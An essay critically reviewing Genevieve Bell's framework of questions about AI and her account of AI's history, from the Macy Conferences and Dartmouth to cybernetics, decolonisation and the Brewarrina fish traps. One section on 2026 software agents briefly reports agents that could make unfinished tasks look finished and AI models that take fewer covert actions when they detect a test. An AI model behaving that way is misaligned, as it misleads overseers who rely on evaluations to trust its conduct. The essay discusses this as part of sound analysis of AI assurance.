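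Bell admitted at WIRED25 that she did not have the answers. Nally (2018), in *Genevieve Bell on our tech future*, reported that she called her government lecture "a conversation". She gave her fullest reply in the 2021 oration to public servants, where she suggested that cybernetics had lasted because it was "a framework not a prescription". She recalled a colleague's early advice to spend less time solving problems and more time asking questions, and added that her school had since learned to "expect better answers" as well.

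She was talking about cybernetics, but her reply also applies to her list of questions, and it is partly right. Detailed rules for lifts would be useless for trucks, and rules written for the AI of 2018 would have missed chatbots. But a framework can last a long time without changing any decision. UL 4600, the safety standard for driverless vehicles, shows one way to avoid this. Like Bell's questions, it doesn't prescribe a design. It gives engineers long lists of things to consider, but it also requires the developer to argue in writing, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough, and an independent assessor checks the argument. Bell's questions could work the same way if a regulator or buyer refused to go ahead without written answers.

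### Six questions for a software agent in 2026

In 2017 Bell imagined a conference's bot haggling with the venue's bot over the price of coffee. Software agents can now do that and can also write and run code for hours, so they are a fair test of her list of questions.

Such an agent is highly autonomous because it picks its own steps. Its agency depends on its permissions and on who can stop it. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, though a customer running an agent needs a stop button too. On assurance, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes giving employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

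The answers to her questions about interfaces, indicators and intent are weaker. The interface should include a record that a person can follow, which is hard to provide when agents interact mostly with each other. The number of finished tasks is a poor indicator if an agent can make an unfinished task look finished. On intent, the developer, the employer and the user may all want different things.

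Bell never asks whether a system behaves the same when it detects that it is being tested. A lift behaves the same either way, but regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars did not. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that AI models took fewer covert actions when they detected a test. An agent could therefore pass every assurance check and still behave worse in use.

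## How she uses the history of AI

Bell tells the history of AI in almost every talk. She thinks the people who named the field in 1956 dropped most of what an earlier group had found interesting, and that everyone since has built on what remained. Her outline is sound, but several details are wrong, and a few of those errors matter.

### Interviewing AI

Her mock interview with AI is older than her list of questions. She presented it in New York in September 2016, and Boing Boing's *An ethnographic interview with an AI* (2016) called it "a surprisingly useful tool". She presented it again in New Zealand as *Talking to Artificial Intelligence* (2017), and then in Sydney. In 2021 she published a chapter called "Talking to AI" in a handbook of cultural anthropology.

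In discussing AI's name, Bell went back to the 1950s, when "artificial" was a compliment. According to the Conffab transcript, she grouped the word with rayon and artificial sugar, and joked that anyone naming the field today would call it "bespoke". She also noted that "intelligence" suggests reason and leaves out emotion. This is a good account of how the name sounded, but John McCarthy, the mathematician who chose it, had different reasons. McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that he and Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a book with the deliberately modest title *Automata Studies*, and that many of the papers disappointed him. For the summer project, he wanted a name that made the goal clear.

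Bell's question about who raised AI led her to people missing from the usual story, above all Alan Turing. She suggested that his work fell out of circulation because of his prosecution for homosexuality and his death. In his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy says he once asked a panel of AI pioneers and found that none had read Turing's 1950 paper early on. He attributes this instead to the paper's publication in a British philosophy journal, and says it became well known only after an anthology reprinted it in 1956.

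Bell got her best material from Spradley's contrast questions, which are about what a thing is not. People say "female astronaut" because they assume that an astronaut is a man, and Bell examined "Australian AI" in the same way. This led her to the example of a Volvo that couldn't cope with kangaroos, which she blamed on the kangaroo's two legs. Volvo's engineers gave a better explanation in 2017, and it also illustrates her point more clearly. Their system used the ground to judge how far away an animal was, so a kangaroo in mid-hop looked more distant than it was. The designers had tested the system on animals that keep their feet on the ground.

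The interview is flawed as research because Bell had to supply AI's answers herself, whereas Spradley's interviewees could correct the anthropologist. Putting her questions to a chatbot, as anyone now can, doesn't fix this. A chatbot asked who raised it will probably mention Dartmouth because so much of its training text does, and its developer will have trained it in how to talk about itself. Bell was really doing history, with an anthropologist's interest in names and family trees, so it is fair to check her account as history.

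### Old stories and the fear of machines

Bell's history of AI includes a lot of fiction, such as the golem of Jewish legend, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. It also includes Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical duck of the 1730s, which walked, ate and seemed to digest its food but actually released preloaded droppings. She argues that Western audiences fear AI partly because they have heard for centuries that bringing things to life ends badly.

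In her Seriously Social interview, she added that these fears are "not irrational". She cited the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who thought that people afraid of robots are really afraid of what humans do to each other. He said that humans, not robots, had bombed Hiroshima. She also warned that blaming Hollywood makes it too easy to dismiss people's worries. Three years later she came close to doing this herself when she told Gibb that people who expect killer robots grew up on science fiction.

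Mori's answer covers only the harm that people intend. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, gave a different reason for concern in *Science* in 1960. He wrote that if people give a fast machine a goal and can't step in while it runs, they had better be sure that the goal is what they really want. He illustrated this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, but the problem would exist without any stories about it. Bell wants to revive Wiener's field, so it is odd that she explains the fear of machines mainly through fiction.

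### From the Macy Conferences to Dartmouth

Her central contrast is between the Macy Conferences and the Dartmouth summer project. At the ten Macy Conferences, held from 1946 to 1953, mathematicians and engineers met psychiatrists, biologists and anthropologists to discuss what brains, machines and societies had in common. Margaret Mead and her then husband Gregory Bateson were among the anthropologists. In 1955, McCarthy, Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer research project at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe any feature of intelligence so precisely that "a machine can be made to simulate it".

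In her essay for engineers, Bell says that three ideas got lost between the two: feedback, the habit of questioning the world one is making, and the idea of systems that include technology, people and ecology together. The proposal largely supports her claim. It lists seven topics, from language and neural networks to creativity, and none is about who would use the machines or how this would affect them. She is less fair when she says the group seemed to know the answers already. They admitted, for example, that their idea about language had "never been very precisely formulated".

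She also oversimplifies the Macy meetings. In her account Mead and Bateson curated them, but the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired all ten. According to *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, a central topic was how brains compare with computers and whether machines could learn from their environments, which is close to the Dartmouth agenda. Shannon took part in both sets of meetings, as Bell notes. In the Macy discussions, "environment" meant whatever surrounded an animal or a machine. The ecological cybernetics that Bell admires came mostly later, in Bateson's writing of the 1960s and 1970s.

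Funding doesn't clearly separate AI from cybernetics either. Bell writes that AI was "all about business from its very beginnings", and in 2023 she mistakenly called Shannon the chief technology officer of Bell Labs, where he was a mathematician. IBM, Bell Labs and the RAND Corporation did support their own researchers' attendance at Dartmouth. But according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Rockefeller Foundation had already paid for Wiener's research on feedback when it gave Dartmouth $7,500 as a "modest gamble". McCarthy recalled that IBM only tolerated AI. Wiener had developed much of his thinking about feedback while working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns.

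The workshop itself was somewhat disappointing. People came for short periods that did not all overlap, and McCarthy recalled "no real joint work". In *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, Mitchell concludes that the workshop still mattered because it set AI apart from related fields and fixed its main topics. This is close to Bell's view.

### Von Neumann, Skinner and the socialists

Bell made three claims in Sydney about where the Dartmouth group came from, and all three are wrong or badly overstated.

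She called the mathematician John von Neumann the workshop's "silent godfather", who organised it from the background. McCarthy says the idea was his own, and Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* names him as the organiser. McCarthy mentions von Neumann only as one of several scientists he knew to be interested in intelligent machines, and by then von Neumann was dying of cancer. In her *Griffith Review* essay, Bell also calls von Neumann the creator of ENIAC, which she describes as a stored-memory computer. John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert designed ENIAC, and it originally had no stored program. Von Neumann's 1945 report was about its successor. None of this affects her argument about Dartmouth, but for someone interested in who gets left out, it is awkward that she credited ENIAC to the more famous von Neumann and omitted its designers and the six women who first programmed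 it.

The claim about B. F. Skinner, the behavioural psychologist, does more harm. Bell said the Dartmouth group took its model of the mind from him, with electrical impulses going in and coming out, and so had no place for emotion or the unconscious. The group's proposal doesn't mention Skinner, and he refused to explain behaviour by what happens inside the head, which is what the group wanted to specify. Her claim has some basis, because Minsky had built a machine in 1951 that learned by reward, like a rat in a maze. But McCarthy wrote that the group looked at human behaviour only "as a clue" to ways of getting tasks done. Bell uses Skinner to explain why AI's founders had such a limited idea of a person, but most of them weren't trying to describe a person at all, which may not be a failing.

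Her most damaging mistake is about why cybernetics lost. She said that talk of steering society began to feel "too close to socialism" in 1950s America, that the conversation "gets shut down", and that AI appeared in its place. There was some suspicion of cybernetics, and the FBI kept a file on Wiener, who had refused to do military work. But the standard history, Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), doesn't fit her account. A review from Technology and Society describes the 1950s as the heyday of cybernetics in Kline's account, with the crisis coming at the end. Meanwhile, Soviet writers were attacking cybernetics as a capitalist pseudoscience. After the Soviet Union changed its mind, a CIA analyst worried about falling behind helped to found the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964.

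The mathematician John McCarthy's own explanation is pettier and more convincing. He said he chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to "escape association with" cybernetics. He thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to accept Wiener as a guru or have to argue with him. In the 1960s AI's leaders drew firm boundaries to keep out some cybernetic approaches. So Bell had good grounds for saying in her 2021 oration that AI "seeks to erase" cybernetics, but the person responsible was John McCarthy, not Senator Joseph McCarthy.

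Why cybernetics was dropped matters because Bell wants to bring it back. Researchers dropped it partly because they preferred other methods, so she needs to show that they were wrong to do so. If politicians had suppressed a promising field, reviving it would need little further defence.

### Bringing back feedback

Her best example is feedback, which she defined in the oration as an arrangement in which a system's output is also its future input. The simplest case is a thermostat, which measures a cold room and turns the heater on, then measures the warmer room and turns it off. Wiener took the word "cybernetics" from the Greek for a helmsman, who turns the rudder, feels the boat respond and corrects the turn.

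Bell wants people and their surroundings to count as part of the loop. In her smart lift example, if a lift is already waiting at coffee time, a few more people may decide to go out then, and their trips strengthen the pattern in the data. An engineer who studied only the software would miss the lift's influence on when people go out.

Computer scientists have found the same kind of loop in policing, where the stakes are much higher. Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that software that sends police to the areas with the most recorded crime can keep sending them back to the same place, regardless of the true crime rate, because officers record crime where they patrol.

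But feedback returned to AI with neural networks, which engineers train by repeatedly measuring a network's error and using the result to adjust its connections. Research on neural networks was already part of cybernetics before AI's early leaders turned to logic and symbols, according to Communications of the ACM. Neural networks now run nearly all the AI that people use. Much of what Wiener would have called cybernetics now counts as AI, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) notes. Bell's complaint is fair about the wider loop through users, workers and power stations, which is still easy for a developer to ignore.

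### Decolonising AI

The abstract of Bell's Fay Gale Lecture, *Decolonising Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), presents decolonisation as a tool for disrupting the research agenda of 1956 by finding other ancestors for AI. She expanded on this on the Thriving on Overload podcast in 2023. Colonisers, she said, take power, often violently, erase what was there before and impose their own tidy order. Historians such as Ranajit Guha read British colonial records against the grain and recovered the reasons behind Indian resistance that officials had dismissed as senseless. Bell wanted to read the Dartmouth proposal in the same way, asking who was in the room, whose interests they served and what they left out.

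She also looked for other starting points for AI. She mentioned Japan's mechanical dolls and the automata that Islamic engineers built up to a thousand years ago, and said their makers cared about beauty, ritual and pleasure. In Australia, she said, colleagues such as Angie Abdilla and Tyson Yunkaporta were asking what AI would look like if it began from kinship and responsibility. These are good prompts for a designer, but the contrast with Europe is weaker, because Europe produced Vaucanson's duck as well as the steam engine, and his audiences wanted pleasure too.

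The phrase caught on, though it's hard to say how much Bell had to do with it. Later in 2018 Shakir Mohamed, a machine-learning researcher at DeepMind, linked to a video of her lecture in an essay. He was ambivalent about the phrase. He thought the most relevant kind of decolonisation for AI was the constant questioning of settled knowledge, but researchers were already doing this under headings such as fairness and accountability. He also took seriously an objection from the scholars Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who insist that decolonisation means returning Indigenous land and is not a metaphor for other improvements. The objection also applies to Bell, because her version would not return any land.

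In 2020 Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac published a longer paper with more concrete targets, including the treatment of low-paid data workers and the testing of new systems in countries with weak safeguards. According to the university's entry for Bell's lecture, Rachel Adams's "Can Artificial Intelligence Be Decolonized?" lists the lecture as one of the earliest academic uses of the phrase. That shows Bell used the phrase early, but it is weak evidence that she influenced others.

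### An exhibition, a poem and a river

Bell searches for other starting points most fully in her 2021 essay "Touching the future". The essay opens with a photograph of seven young white men on a lawn at Dartmouth, then moves to *Cybernetic Serendipity*, an exhibition of computer art that Jasia Reichardt curated in London in 1968. The exhibition showed work by 325 participants and drew as many as 60,000 visitors. Bell's favourite piece, by a Japanese collective called the Computer Technique Group, is a drawing in which a square gradually turns into a woman's profile and back. In its manifesto, the group promised to restrain the computer "from serving established power".

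They printed the drawing at an IBM centre in Tokyo. IBM and the US State Department helped pay for the exhibition, and Boeing and a US Air Force laboratory took part. Bell reports all of this in Griffith Review. Large companies and the American government supported the adventurous work as well as the narrow kind, so their money can't by itself explain why the Dartmouth group left people out, though Bell doesn't draw that conclusion.

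Bell also uses Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem, which imagines a "cybernetic meadow" where mammals and computers live in harmony, "all watched over by machines of loving grace". She says the machines that watch people now seem to lack the grace. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used the same line in 2024 as the title of an essay about the good that powerful AI could do. Since the poem suits both Bell's criticism and Amodei's optimism, it is not much of a guide to what anyone should build.

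The Brewarrina fish traps are a better guide, because people built and ran them. They are dry-stone walls and ponds in the Barwon River, nearly half a kilometre long. The Ngemba people and their neighbours used them to catch fish swimming in either direction and at different water levels. Bell visited in December 2018, during a drought. She came to think that the stones mattered less than the system around them, which included generations of knowledge about water and fish, constant upkeep, and gatherings of several Aboriginal nations. She also wondered why her schoolbooks on Australian engineering had never mentioned the traps.

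The uncertain age of the Brewarrina fish traps is a problem for Bell's claim to Gorman that they are the oldest known site of human technology at scale. Global Voices' *Australia's Brewarrina fish traps may be the oldest human construction in the world* (2026) gives claims ranging from 1,000 to 40,000 years and says that nobody has verified the age scientifically. Sea Gardens' *Baiame's ngunnhu* cites a 1994 estimate of about 3,000 years. Archaeologists can't radiocarbon-date the stones. People have lived in western New South Wales for more than 40,000 years, but that doesn't show when they built the traps. Even the essay, which notes the dispute, calls the traps "certainly the oldest" of their kind in Australia, although archaeologists have dated part of a similar system for catching eels, at Budj Bim in Victoria, to about 6,600 years ago.

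The mistake only slightly weakens her argument. The archaeologist Duncan Wright said in 2015 that the traps would be just as important if they were only 1,000 years old, and no computer system has lasted even 100 years.

It's harder to say what a software engineer should copy. The traps lasted because people kept repairing them and followed rules about their use, but developers often replace an AI model within a year. Settlers took stones from the traps for the foundations of buildings and cleared others to let paddle steamers through. Bell gives 1915 as the last documented use, although local people still fish there when they can. The system depended on maintenance, and it broke down when more powerful outsiders wanted the river for something else, not because the design failed. For people who run power grids, that is a grimmer but probably more useful lesson than building things to last.

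### The aims of 1956, seventy years on

In the same essay Bell wrote that "the AI that was promised in 1956 has not emerged". The proposal had four aims: to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve kinds of problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. When Bell listed these aims for Gorman, she described the last as a machine that would "learn for itself". Learning is much easier than self-improvement, and by the time of the workshop Arthur Samuel already had results from a checkers program that learned.

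Her statement was defensible in February 2021, when GPT-3 wrote fluent prose but was unreliable at reasoning, and nobody thought it was improving itself. It was out of date by late 2026.

- **Language.** More than a billion people use AI, and many of them simply type or speak to it as they would to a person.
- **Abstractions and concepts.** In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the verdict of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years: the proof invents a completely new construction.
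- **Problems reserved for humans.** AFP (October 2026), in *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*, described an engineer who used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. A month later came a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, which mathematicians had sought since 1859.
- **Self-improvement.** This one is only partly met. METR (November 2026), in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been up to October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found that two models given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

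In their 1955 proposal, AI's founders expected to describe intelligence precisely and then program the description. Nobody has described language precisely enough to program a chatbot that way, so engineers trained neural networks on huge amounts of text instead. Bell told Gorman that in some ways nothing had changed since 1956, and in 2023 she still compared AI to a production line that breaks thinking into tiny pieces. That comparison fits the proposal much better than it fits the systems that eventually achieved most of its aims.
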